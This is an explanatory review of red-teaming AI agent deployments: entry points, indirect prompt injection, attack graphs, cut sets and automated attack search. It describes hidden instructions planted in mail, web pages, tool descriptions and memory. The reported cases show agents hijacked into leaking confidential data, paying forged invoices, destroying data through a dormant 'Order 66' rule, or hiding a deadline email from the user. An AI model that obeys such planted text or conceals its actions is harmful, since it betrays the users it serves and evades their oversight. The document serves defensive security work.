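# Finding the most vulnerable parts of an AI agent deployment through simulated attacks

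## What can be attacked in an AI agent deployment

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, software that produces text in response to text, chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as searching the web, editing files or sending email. The model can do this only as part of an agent deployment, which connects it to tools, data feeds, sensors, memory, permissions and checking components. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrid software systems, part conventional program and part AI model. An organisation that runs an agent faces the usual flaws of software and the newer problem that text from strangers can steer the model. An attacker needs only one workable way in, and the defender rarely has the staff or money to guard every part equally well. Simulated attacks, in which testers play the attacker, help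 the defender decide which parts to protect first.

### How an agent runs

An agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers a question in one pass. The agent receives a task, reads the content the task calls for, and produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to use a tool. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The model reads the result along with everything before it and acts again. In the version of the loop in *AttriGuard* (2026), this repeats until the model produces an output without a tool call, which ends the run until the user writes again.

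*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) divides the loop more finely, into perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation of the result and reflection on the agent's own output. Simple agents skip planning and reflection, and only agents with a store of documents or memories use retrieval. The loop matters for security because each round adds text to the context, and some of that text comes from people the user has never met.

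A hypothetical office assistant at a small firm works in three kinds of session, all using the same language model. The firm has also connected one tool from an outside supplier. The deployment loads the tool's description, a short text explaining what the tool does and how to call it, in every session, whether or not anyone uses the tool.

| Session | Content outsiders can influence | What the assistant can do |
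|---|---|---|
| Email | Incoming mail; the third-party tool's description | Send mail |
| Web | Web pages; the third-party tool's description | Send mail, open private files |
| Invoice | Invoices; the third-party tool's description | Pay |

### The parts an attacker can use

An entry point is any place where content an attacker can influence reaches the agent. Tool results are the most obvious entry points. *LivePI* (2026), a test suite for attacks on agents, lists email, group-chat messages, local files, web pages, code repositories and the responses of other programs. Most of these reach the model as tool results.

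Tool descriptions can influence an agent before it calls any tool, because they are already in its context. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who put instructions into a tool's name or description, or malicious code into the tool itself. A data feed can do damage without containing any instructions. For example, a filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch a false account number in an invoice.

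An attack through memory can cause harm long after it is planted. If the office assistant kept notes on suppliers, a false note planted in March could misdirect a payment in May. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that the planting looks like a normal write to memory and the damage begins with a normal read, so neither session's record contains both events. Shahriar and colleagues similarly observe that memory attacks enter the agent's loop through a query or a write, first show at retrieval, and may change the agent's choice of action only some turns later. The part that let the attack in then differs from the part that visibly failed, so analysts also draw deployments as graphs of connected components.

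Sensors include cameras, microphones and, for agents that operate a computer, the screenshots they work from. Filters that inspect text cannot detect an attack contained in an image.

Once inside a deployment, an attacker aims to misuse the agent's permissions, which are the actions the deployment allows the agent to take. A route is a chain from an entry point through the agent's components to a harmful use of a permission. Shahriar and colleagues note that agents working through a graphical interface often inherit the user's full privileges for the session, and that downstream logs then don't show whether the agent or the user took an action.

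Checking components are supposed to interrupt such routes. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (safety and testing report) for Claude Opus 5 describes two that the company uses in some products. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Checkers can fail too. Shahriar and colleagues recount a criticism of OS-Harm, a test suite for agents that operate computers, that the language model scoring the attacks was itself vulnerable to the injections it was scoring. There is no obvious reason why a language model that checks for attacks in a live deployment would be immune.

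Chu argues for sorting threats by component rather than by type of attack, because two attacks with the same name may need quite different controls. He supports this with a formal result that a check that reads only one kind of data gains no power to detect an attack whose payload appears only in another kind. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it matters in practice because, for example, a scanner on the firm's incoming mail won't catch a poisoned tool description.

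The amount of published research on each part of an agent is a poor guide to which part is weakest. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 74 papers on threats to agents by entry point and found that over half used the conversation, meaning the user's query or the developer's standing instructions. Tool responses appeared in 24 papers, messages between agents in 5, and the agent's own reflections in none. They attribute the focus on conversation largely to convenience, since researchers can test it without building any tools or memory.

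### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a supplier sends the firm a newsletter. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, is an instruction for any AI assistant summarising the message to finish with a recipe for lemon cake. A clerk asks the firm's AI assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the summary ends with the recipe. The assistant read the mail as the clerk wanted, and no software broke in the usual sense, but the model treated a sentence in the mail as part of the clerk's request.

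Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content the agent reads while working for someone else. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent's own input. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority. A web page's author has the right to decide what the page contains, and a tool's supplier has the right to return data, but neither has the right to redefine the user's task. The deployment fails to preserve that distinction when it puts the user's instructions, web pages and tool data into one context. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as a new form of an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

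When a model has tools, an injected instruction can do more than make it produce odd text. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how such an instruction can change which tool the model selects, what values it passes to the tool, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which one scenario involved an assistant checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. A fake marketing email had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which would still look ordinary to the user. Most scenarios required this kind of concealment as well as the harmful action.

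Criminals have started to try prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users. Finding out how often such emails work requires a test.

### Threat models and attack success rates

A test result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to be able to see, change and try. Kim and colleagues distinguish attackers by position: an outsider who can only alter content the agent may later read, someone with access to the agent's input, and an insider with access to its components. For the office assistant, these might be a stranger with the firm's email address, an employee, and whoever administers the system. Attackers also differ in knowledge. A black-box attacker can only send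 inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters. Chu adds the attacker's goal and persistence, since a single attempt and a campaign over months are different threats. A threat model should also state whether the attacker can revise an attack in response to the defence (an adaptive attack) or must use one fixed beforehand (a static attack).

The competition is a good example of an explicit threat model. The attacker controlled a fixed portion of one external source, saw the whole preceding conversation, and knew exactly which action to aim for. The agent then had one turn to respond. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually know much less, and call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That claim is slightly too strong, because the bound holds only against attackers no more skilled than the 464 participants.

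The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of simulated attacks that reach the attacker's goal. This rate depends on what counts as one attack. In one competition, competitors produced 8,648 successes in 271,588 chats, a rate of about 3.2%. But they submitted only 67,634 attacks for judging, after seeing how the agent reacted, and the same successes are about 12.8% of those submissions. The rate also depends on which step testers count as success. Shahriar and colleagues cite WASP, a test suite for web agents, where up to 85.7% of attacks succeeded at an intermediate step and 16.7% achieved the attacker's whole aim.

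Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5 shows how far two honest counts can diverge. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, yet 13 of the 40 scenarios fell at least once. If every attempt in every scenario had carried the same 0.56% chance, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would have been

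1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 0.67,

and about 27 scenarios would have fallen. Only 13 did, so the successes were bunched in a minority of scenarios. An average conceals this bunching, and anyone deciding what to protect needs to know about it.

### Three meanings of "most vulnerable"

The "most vulnerable" part of a deployment may mean the part that gives way most readily once an attack arrives (ease), the part attackers can reach most often (reach), or the part where a successful attack does the most damage (harm).

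CAISI's experiments on a model from October 2024 show how ease, harm and reach differ. The testers tried to hijack an agent into five different tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. Data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that defenders should still take it seriously because of the harm it would do. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was both easy and very harmful. When the testers made 25 attempts at each attack instead of one, the average success rate rose to 80% because the attacker had more chances, and reach largely determines how many chances an attacker gets.

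In the office assistant, the three meanings of "vulnerable" point to different parts. Anyone with the firm's address can email it as often as they like, so many people could attack the inbox, but the worst an email session can do is send mail, which is still serious if the mail contains something confidential. Invoice sessions may be hard to attack but still deserve attention because they end in payments. Web sessions have both private files and the ability to send mail, and Anthropic singles out the combination of access to private data and the power to act as especially dangerous. To change the third-party tool's description, an outsider would first have to compromise the supplier, which may be difficult, but a single change would then appear in every session, including those that can make payments. Ranking these parts requires a rule for combining likelihood with harm.

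### Why testing the language model alone is not enough

The choice of model matters. Attack success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not consistently more resistant. These figures are useful to a firm choosing between models, but not for deciding which part of its deployment to protect. The office assistant uses the same model in every session, so the inbox, the web pages and the invoices would all have the same score.

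The same model can also have very different attack success rates in different environments. VentureBeat, reporting on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, gives a success rate of 0% across 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and safeguards off, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Attacks on the later Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios, but The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. These comparisons are rough because the scenarios differ as well as the surfaces, and they can't isolate the component responsible. They do show that a single figure for a model isn't enough to identify a deployment's weak points.

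The software around a model also affects how well it resists attacks. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. Other software can weaken resistance. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which GPT-4o, an older model, refused every malicious request when tested alone, but refused fewer as parts of a web agent were added. Clear refusals fell to 93.3% when the user's goal was moved into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), to 73.3% when the agent also produced its actions step by step, and to 53.3% when it also received a running record of events. These figures do not carry over to indirect injection, because the requests were openly malicious and came from the user.

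## Tracing routes from untrusted inputs to harmful permissions

A tester can learn a lot about a deployment before running any attacks. The tester first lists its entry points, permissions and data flows, which are the places where one part's output becomes another's input. The tester then follows the flows from each entry point to each permission and writes down every route. This takes a few minutes for the office assistant. Each of its three sessions has two entry points. The web session has two permissions and the others have one each, so there are eight pairs of entry point and permission to consider.

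The list of permissions should record what the agent's credentials allow, which may be more than its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in agents that query company databases. These agents may connect through a shared service account with broader rights than the employee asking the question, so a list based on the employee's rights would leave out everything else the account can read.

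Larger deployments need software to do the tracing. *AgentSecGraph*, the tool in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), builds a map of dependencies from an agent's source code. It treats a sensitive operation as the starting point for analysis, because the danger also depends on how the operation is used. For example, running a command that a developer fixed in advance is much safer than running one the model has just written. *AgentLens* (2026) searches a similar map for routes from entry points to security-critical operations. Because agents call the same tools repeatedly, the search produces many overlapping routes. The tool discards any route that lies wholly inside a longer one, and a language model then writes test attacks for the remaining routes.

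A team without such software can manually check the five reference routes in *SoK* (2026). One runs from a user's message straight to a tool, another from outside content through the model to a tool, and a third from one agent to its peers. *SoK* claims that the five routes cover most observed exploits, though this may partly reflect which exploits researchers have looked for.

### From facts to an attack graph

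An attack graph is a diagram of the steps an attacker can take, in which each successful step makes others possible. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea from network security to applications in which several AI agents work together. Its tool extends MulVAL, an open-source program that uses logic to derive attack graphs.

The analyst first records which agents receive the user's input, which produce the final output, and which tools each agent can run. The analyst also records which agents pass data to each other directly, which do so through shared storage, and which exchange data with the internet. To capture weaknesses, the analyst lists the language model behind each agent, the known attacks that work on that model, and any protection the agent lacks, such as an input filter.

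Rules then turn facts into conclusions. A rule has a list of conditions, and its conclusion holds when all of them hold. One of the two test applications was a trip planner with three agents in a row. The first extracts the city and dates from the user's request, the second researches the city online, and the third writes the itinerary. Three rules describe an attack on it:

1. An attacker can inject instructions into an agent if the agent receives user input, its model has a known weakness to injected links, and nothing filters that input.
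2. An attacker can make an agent overreach if the agent receives data from one that satisfies rule 1, its model has a matching weakness, and it exchanges data with the internet.
3. The application will misinform the user if the agent that writes the final output receives data from one that satisfies rule 2 and its model accepts planted content.

The facts satisfy the rules one after another, so the graph is a single chain. It starts at the first agent and ends with an itinerary that sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. In a more complicated application, ATAG starts with every rule an attacker can already use, adds every rule that their conclusions make usable, and copies the route wherever it branches. It stops when no rule extends any route.

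ATAG also produces risk scores. An agent's score is its number of connections, as a stand-in for impact, multiplied by the attack success rate recorded for its model. A route's score comes from multiplying the scores along it, and where several rules lead to the same conclusion, ATAG uses the highest. Leaving aside the separate weight that each rule carries, a route with three steps that each succeed half the time would score

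0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

These scores are less reliable than the graph. Multiplying the success rates gives the right probability only if each rate assumes the earlier steps succeeded. All the agents in both test applications used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so an attack that gets past one agent may well get past the next, and the true chance could be closer to 0.5. The number of connections is also a poor measure of impact, since an agent with only one connection might be able to pay invoices. The success rates come from a database of only 44 records, compiled from three papers and the team's own attacks. As Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, most papers that introduce attacks test a model outside any deployment.

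The graph has its own problems, as the second application, an automated email responder, shows. One agent receives the user's request and delegates the work to others, which fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer the mail. In the demonstrated attack, a stranger's email got the answering agent to reply with details of confidential messages. But the graph for this attack starts with an injection into the delegating agent, because the rules allow a first injection only where an agent receives user input. If the firm filtered only the user's requests, the published rules would produce no routes, even though the malicious email would still arrive through the mailbox.

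Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. Because they had written the rules to describe those attacks, this is good evidence that the notation can express a multi-step attack but hardly any that it can find one.

### Minimal cut sets

A route map is mainly useful for finding changes that block many routes at once. A minimal cut set is a set of conditions such that removing them all blocks every route to a given harm, and restoring any one of them reopens a route. Minimal cut sets can differ in size.

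Take the office assistant and the harm "a private file is sent out". Only the web session can open private files, so the harm requires

(malicious web page OR malicious tool description) AND the model obeys AND it can open private files AND it can send.

This gives four minimal cut sets:

- the model's obedience to injected text
- access to private files
- the ability to send
- the web page and the tool description together

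The two entry points form a cut set only together. If the firm shows the assistant only approved web pages, an attacker who has compromised the tool's supplier still has a complete route. That restriction helps because compromising a supplier is harder than publishing a web page, but a cut set doesn't account for how difficult each route is.

"The ability to send" includes more than sending mail. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that a tool can pass stolen data to an attacker by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. The web session has to request web addresses to do its job, so if the firm withdraws only the permission to send mail, a private file can still leave inside a web request.

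Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, applies cut sets to a much larger harm. The scenario takes its nickname, "Order 66", from the Star Wars command that turns a trusted army against the people it served. A malicious rule lies dormant in many agents until a later message activates it, and the agents then destroy data across an organisation. Six conditions are always necessary:

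- the rule is present
- it survives until needed
- something activates it
- the agents have the authority to act
- valuable targets are within their reach
- containment and recovery fail

Removing any one of the six is a minimal cut.

The attack must also reach many agents. An attacker might ship the rule inside a common component, or plant it later in shared memory, and in both cases broadcast the activating message afterwards. Alternatively, infected agents might pass the rule to one another. The attack therefore has enough reach if

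(shipped AND broadcast) OR (planted AND broadcast) OR passed between agents.

Any effective defence against reach must stop agents infecting each other, because that route needs nothing else. It must also stop either the broadcast or both ways of installing the rule. A company that only scans every component before installing it blocks one way of installing the rule, but leaves the other way and infection between agents open.

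Matsuoka adds that "not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable". Keeping the malicious rule out, or preventing its activation, depends on fallible judgements about the meaning or origin of text. Ordinary software outside the model can block an action, shield a target or keep backups where no agent can alter them. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets doesn't provide this kind of enforcement. For the office assistant, the most attractive cut, the model's obedience, is therefore also the least dependable. Withdrawing file access is less elegant, but the firm can enforce it.

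The scenario remains hypothetical. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that completed the whole chain. The paper's comparison of four designs is also based on reasoning rather than experiment. Matsuoka concludes that a chat-only model without tools offers no route to autonomous destruction, while a network of agents with shared memory, broad tools and common credentials leaves open all three ways of reaching many agents. The list of cuts is complete only if there are no other ways to reach many agents.

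### Two quick screens

Many teams won't draw a graph, but they can use two rules of thumb as a rough substitute. One is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak private data to an attacker. This is the same as the office assistant's formula, except that it assumes the model will obey the attacker, because Willison sees no reliable way to stop models following instructions in the content they read. He has collected dozens of examples in commercial products. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by cutting the route at the sending step, closing the channel through which the data left.

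The web session has the trifecta. So does the email session if it can read older messages, because an inbox is private data even when the assistant can't open files. The invoice session could pay a fraudster without leaking anything. The trifecta doesn't cover that because it deals only with data theft, as Willison (2025) concedes in *New prompt injection papers*.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the screen. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

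- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers actions such as making a payment or deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which a developer could bring within the rule in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A; work without real private data, which removes B; or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

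The invoice session shows where the rule is weak. It reads outsiders' invoices and pays them, so it has A and C, but it has B only if a payment system counts as sensitive. If the firm decides that it doesn't, the session satisfies the rule and can still pay a forged invoice. In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison similarly objected that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe", though it can do harm without any private data. Meta presents the rule only as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection, and warns that a user may approve an action without reading it.

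Memory can also defeat the rule, because the rule applies to one session at a time. A session that reads a note poisoned earlier has taken in untrustworthy input, even if it never visits a web page. The screens also don't help much with setting priorities, since a firm whose three sessions all fail still has to decide where to start.

### What tests of permissions have found

To test whether permissions hold under attack, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, ran 16 attacks against four open-source agents that work on a user's own machine. OpenClaw is the popular original, IronClaw is a reimplementation designed for security, and Nanobot is a deliberately small alternative. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can access.

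The attacker was either a contact with permission to message the agent or the supplier of a malicious skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a task. Both have more access than a stranger who controls only a web page. An attack counted as a success if it reached its goal within three tries. The testers judged this by monitoring the operating system, where they could see file changes and outgoing messages even if the agent's reply didn't mention them. They restored each machine to the same saved state before every run.

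| Agent | Succeeded | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Seven attacks succeeded against each agent, IronClaw and Nanobot, but only 12 applied to IronClaw, compared with 15 for Nanobot. Four had no meaningful equivalent in IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. The totals also give equal weight to listing the agent's contacts and overwriting its code, so they are a poor guide to how much damage an attacker could do.

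Nanobot's sandbox, which confines programs to a restricted area, blocked all five attacks on the host system. The sandbox is off by default, but the testers had turned it on, as the documentation recommends. IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four attacks, and Pirch and colleagues attribute the gaps to minor mistakes. NemoClaw was the only agent that filtered network traffic at the system level and the only one that blocked attempts to fetch arbitrary web addresses.

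Two attacks worked on all four agents: stealing data from another user's session and sending messages to people the agent should not have contacted. The agents are meant to reply only to whoever wrote to them, but all four readily wrote to others. A route map based on the intended design would have left out the permission to message other people.

Most runs used Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked. Some needed rewording, and an attempt to steal another user's data failed on GPT-5.5 within the testing budget. This supports their view that the weaknesses lie mainly in the software around the model.

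NVIDIA's red team, the group that attacks the company's systems to test them, reached similar conclusions in 2026 after six months of assessing agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four recurring failures:

- **Open access.** Some agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
- **Arbitrary code.** Many agents had a tool that runs commands, which an attacker could turn to other purposes. Permission to write files could have the same effect if another program later ran what the agent had written.
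- **No limits on outgoing connections.** Attackers could extract data or open a direct line to the machine.
- **Exposed secrets.** Passwords and access tokens sat in plain text where the agent could read them.

The post also describes which defences hindered the red team, which is useful evidence for deciding where to cut a route. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. Limits on outgoing connections forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their results less reliable. Even then, they sometimes persuaded the agent to reveal its credentials in the chat, so a map of outward channels should include the agent's own replies.

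NVIDIA calls open access the most common of the four failures, but gives no counts or success rates for any of them. The company also has related products to sell. Its post recommends NVIDIA's own sandbox, OpenShell, alongside the widely used Docker, and NemoClaw is also from NVIDIA. The independent tests support the advice about outgoing connections, but 11 of 16 attacks in those tests succeeded against an agent inside an NVIDIA wrapper.

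### Withdrawing permissions one at a time

A cut set identifies what would block an attack, but not how the change would affect the agent's ordinary work. Testing by removal measures both effects. The tester withdraws one permission, repeats the same attacks, and measures how much harm is avoided. The tester also repeats a set of ordinary tasks and counts how many the agent can no longer do. The permission has to be withdrawn in software outside the model, since an instruction not to use a tool leaves the permission in place.

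Suppose the firm runs 200 attacks on the web session, half through web pages and half through the tool description, along with 100 ordinary tasks. The figures below are invented.

| Change | Attacks that sent out a private file (of 200) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 |
| No sending mail | 15 | 85 |
| Mail only to known contacts | 18 | 93 |
| No access to private files | 0 | 50 |

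Removing the assistant's access to mail prevents 25 thefts but also prevents it from completing 10 tasks. In the remaining 15 cases the file left in a web request, which would alert the firm to a channel it had overlooked. Limiting mail to known contacts prevents almost as many thefts, and only 2 tasks are lost. Removing file access prevents all the thefts, but the assistant loses nearly half its usefulness. The best choice depends on how the firm values a stolen file against a lost task, so the firm needs to assign explicit weights to harm.

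Removing one part at a time can give misleading results when an attacker has alternatives. If the firm blocked web pages in this example, the 100 attacks that use them would fail and the harm might appear to halve. But a real attacker who could also reach the tool description would use that instead. When several parts form a cut only in combination, the firm needs to test removing them all at once.

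Pirch and colleagues' results come close to a removal test because NemoClaw is OpenClaw with restrictions around it. The restrictions stopped 5 of the 16 attacks that worked on OpenClaw alone. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents used different messaging services. The study also didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the restrictions prevented.

### What a route map leaves out

A route map shows that a harm is possible, but not how likely each step is. A web page that the model obeys one time in ten thousand produces the same line on the map as one it obeys half the time. Published results for each step don't settle this. Matsuoka warns that evidence for every step doesn't show that anyone has completed the whole route, or that the steps keep the same success rates when combined. Finding the rates requires attacking the assembled deployment and measuring how much each component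 influences the next.

The map also omits any route through a part missing from the inventory. For example, the office assistant's sessions might share a set of notes that the firm forgot to list. A web session with no outward channel could then copy a private file into the notes, and an email session could later send it, even though each session would look safe when examined separately.

Some harms have no single harmful step to mark on a map. Wang and colleagues describe database agents that answer a series of individually permitted queries whose results together reveal something confidential. To catch this, the analyst would need to track what a user has learned over the whole series, because adding the missing entry points to the map wouldn't help.

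An incident can expose a gap in the inventory if investigators trace it back to its entry point. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, show why this is hard. In their main example, a research assistant produces a report containing false information. Investigators can use its log to rule out an invention by the model or a manipulated web page, which leaves a poisoned document in the assistant's knowledge base as the remaining explanation. But the log doesn't record which part of the program read the document. The source code contains 1,895 function calls that could have read it in, and using the log to exclude irrelevant code reduces the number only to 1,518.

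Their tool, Origin, groups code by the kind of information source it handles, so an analyst can look for calls that read from internal stores and ignore those that fetch web pages. In each of eight incidents across five applications, it narrowed the search to a single, correct candidate. Origin needs some labels from the developers, and it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses the next step. The office assistant's model also chooses its next step, so it would help the firm to record from the start where each piece of text in the model's context came from.

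## How simulated attacks are produced

Simulated attacks measure how often an attacker could complete the routes on a map. Each test needs a safe copy of the environment, a legitimate task, a goal for the attacker, an entry point and an automatic check of whether the attack succeeded. For the office assistant, a tester might copy the mail system, fill it with invented messages and ask the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message contains the attacker's text, written to make the assistant forward a confidential message to an outside address. After the run, a program searches the copied outbox for the forwarded message.

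The copy has to be realistic enough for the agent to work normally, but it must not cause harm outside the simulation. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds its copy around OpenClaw, the open-source agent described earlier, and gives it 40 tools that act on simulated data. Programs on the same machine stand in for outside websites and mail servers. An attack counts as a success only if the state of the environment or the records of those programs show that the harm occurred.

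Deciding whether an attack met its goal sometimes takes judgement. In the public competition published in March 2026, most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, so Dziemian and colleagues used a program to look for the harmful action and a language model to score the agent's reply. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the model, so an error by the scoring model could change the result in 34 of them.

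A test should also record whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that stops work whenever it reads something odd is hard to hijack but not very useful. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptGuard, a filter that discards any tool result it flags, on an agent running the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B. Under one scripted attack, the filter cut the hijacking rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but it also cut the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 31.90% to 16.19%.

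### Full runs and frozen moments

AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example of testing a full agent run. It simulates an office workspace, the chat program Slack, a travel service and a bank, and it contains 97 legitimate tasks. Each test pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal. The agent receives the user's task and starts calling tools. At some point a tool returns data containing the attacker's injected text, and the agent continues until it finishes. Separate checks then determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's, because it can do both or neither.

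Researchers still use AgentDojo, but some models now easily resist scripted attacks on its tasks. A study by He and colleagues found that these attacks had average success rates below 1% against two models trained specifically to resist injection.

Full runs take time, and the agent may behave differently on each one. A faster method is to freeze a run at a single moment. In the b3 benchmark, Bazinska and colleagues call this a threat snapshot. A snapshot specifies what is in the model's context, where the attacker's text goes and how to score the model's next output. To test the office assistant this way, the firm would save the model's context just after a web page arrives. It would then put different attacks into the page and check whether the next output is a request to open a private file.

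With a snapshot, the tester can try every attack under the same conditions without running the rest of the session. But a snapshot can't show whether the assistant would have opened that page, or whether a checking component would have blocked the request. As a compromise, the competition started the agent from a frozen conversation but let it make several rounds of tool calls.

In a full run, the agent may never read the injected text. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with agents that operate a phone by reading its screen. When a security researcher chose where to put the text in advance, two agents missed it in 12.0% and 13.3% of tasks, and the third, a small model called GUI-Owl, missed it in 22.9%. A simple test would record these cases as failed attacks, so GUI-Owl would look safer partly because it is worse at navigating. When the testers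 first recorded each agent's usual path and placed the text on it, the miss rates fell to between 3.6% and 6.0%.

The overall attack success rate is therefore a product:

share of runs in which the agent reads the text × success rate in those runs.

If an agent misses the attack text in 22.9% of runs, an attack that always works when read succeeds in only 77.1% of runs. The misses matter because an attacker gains little from a page that the agent rarely opens. But a tester should report how often the agent reads the text separately from how often the attack succeeds once read, since only the second rate measures how easily the attack works after reaching the agent.

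### Scripts, search and people

Scripted attacks take the least effort to produce. A tester writes the text once, or takes it from a library, and can repeat it after every change to the deployment. But scripts cover only the attacks their writer thought of, and the result can depend on which script the tester chooses. When He and colleagues ran five scripted attacks on AgentDojo tasks against Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open-weight model with no added defence, two never succeeded and the other three succeeded between 26.90% and 33.10% of the time. Rong and colleagues tried stating the attacker's aim in a single instruction. This failed in all 576 cases against each of four models, so a tester who tried nothing else would have reported no weaknesses.

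Automated search replaces the fixed script with a program that writes an attack, observes the agent's reaction and revises the text. The cost depends on the part under test. Rong and colleagues' attacker cost $0.08 to $0.12 per case and took under two minutes on average when the agent called tools directly. When the agent used a graphical interface, the attacker cost $0.92 to $4.42 per case and took 52 minutes on average. A team with a fixed budget will be tempted to make fewer attempts on the expensive parts, which may then look safer than they are.

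The search method also matters. He et al. attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with two search programs on the same 40 tasks. Both programs used the same attacker model and had about 250 attempts per task. One succeeded on 20 tasks and the other on 37.

People can invent tricks that nobody has programmed a search to look for. The 2026 competition offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted about 272,000 attempts over three weeks, which is roughly 15 cents per attempt before the organisers' staff and computing costs. But participants choose what to attack and have an incentive to repeat whatever wins. Dziemian and colleagues report that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Zou and colleagues ran a similar competition, ART, in 2025, and the results of both suggest that a model's resistance depends heavily on its family and training.

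### How automated attackers search

*SkillAttack* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' add-on skills for flaws. The attacker writes the user's prompt but can't alter the skill, so this tests for hostile users rather than indirect prompt injection. A language model first reads the skill's instructions and code and lists up to five weak points. Another model writes a harmless-looking request aimed at each one. If the request fails, the program compares the agent's actions to the planned attack path and revises the request, for up to five rounds.

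The team tested 10 models on 171 skills and counted a skill as broken if any of these attacks worked. Depending on the model, the attacker broke 73% to 93% of skills that already contained openly malicious instructions and 56% to 88% of skills with subtler ones. Among the 100 most popular skills in OpenClaw's public registry, which nobody had sabotaged for the test, the attacker broke 9% to 26%. A single openly malicious request never broke more than 4% of these popular skills.

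Persistence accounted for much of the difference. Only about 24% of the successful attacks first worked in the first two rounds, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the rest. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview audited the skills, judged the attacks and was also one of the 10 targets, so its mistakes could affect the results in several places.

Conartist attacks an agent through outside content over several steps. It plants false information that makes a harmful action look like part of the user's task, then checks whether the agent accepts or questions it. If the agent refuses, Conartist uses the agent's stated reasons to plan the next step. Within three attempts, it succeeded in 17.19% of cases against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 32.12% against Qwen3.5-Plus. On a graphical interface, it succeeded in 16 of 24 cases against Qwen3.5-Plus and 4 of 24 against Claude Sonnet 5.5, but 24 cases are too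 few for a precise estimate.

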